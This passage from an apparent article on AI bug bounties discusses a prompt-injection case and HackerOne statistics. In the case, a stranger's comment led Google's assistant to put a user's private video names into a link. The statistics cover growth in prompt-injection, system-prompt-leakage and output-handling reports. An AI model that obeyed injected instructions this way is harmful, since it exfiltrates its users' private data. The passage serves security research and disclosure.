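The second version should have qualified for a bounty. The creator was trusting Google's own assistant, and a stranger's comment made it put private information into a link. Google could fix that without teaching anyone to be more suspicious, for example by stopping the assistant from writing links to outside sites. Google does have a point that this attack needed a click, unlike the Bard attack. The post's title also overstates the result, because the attack leaked only the names of videos.

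Thacker's advice on reports applies well here. Hunters should explain what a real attacker could gain, demonstrate it, and say why the company receiving the report is the one that can fix it.

### HackerOne's figures

AI has become a regular part of bounty work. HackerOne (2025) reported that valid reports of prompt injection rose by 540% in a year. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report*, which covers the year to June 2025, puts the rise in all valid AI reports at 210% and the rise in rewards for them at 339%, so the average reward per valid AI report rose by about 40%. About 65% of the growth came from security problems such as prompt injection and exposed connections to models. The rest came from safety problems such as unethical uses and unreliable output.

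The next year's figures suggest that growth slowed sharply. HackerOne (2026) gives a 222% rise in valid AI reports over two years, barely more than the 210% it had given for the first year alone. If HackerOne counted the same way both times, the number of valid reports grew by only about 4% in the year to June 2026.

The counts of programmes are harder to compare. HackerOne reported in a 2025 press release that 1,121 programmes included AI in their scope, a rise of 270% in one year. But HackerOne's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* says this total also included programmes that had merely received a valid AI report. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), chief executive Kara Sprague says the number with AI in scope doubled in two years. This slower but still substantial growth is probably the better guide to how many more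 companies are inviting hunters to test their AI products.

System prompt leakage was the fastest-growing type of AI report over those two years, up 557%. A leaked system prompt can help a hunter find a more serious flaw, but it may do little harm by itself. Reports of improper output handling, which can let a browser run code the model wrote, rose by 264%.
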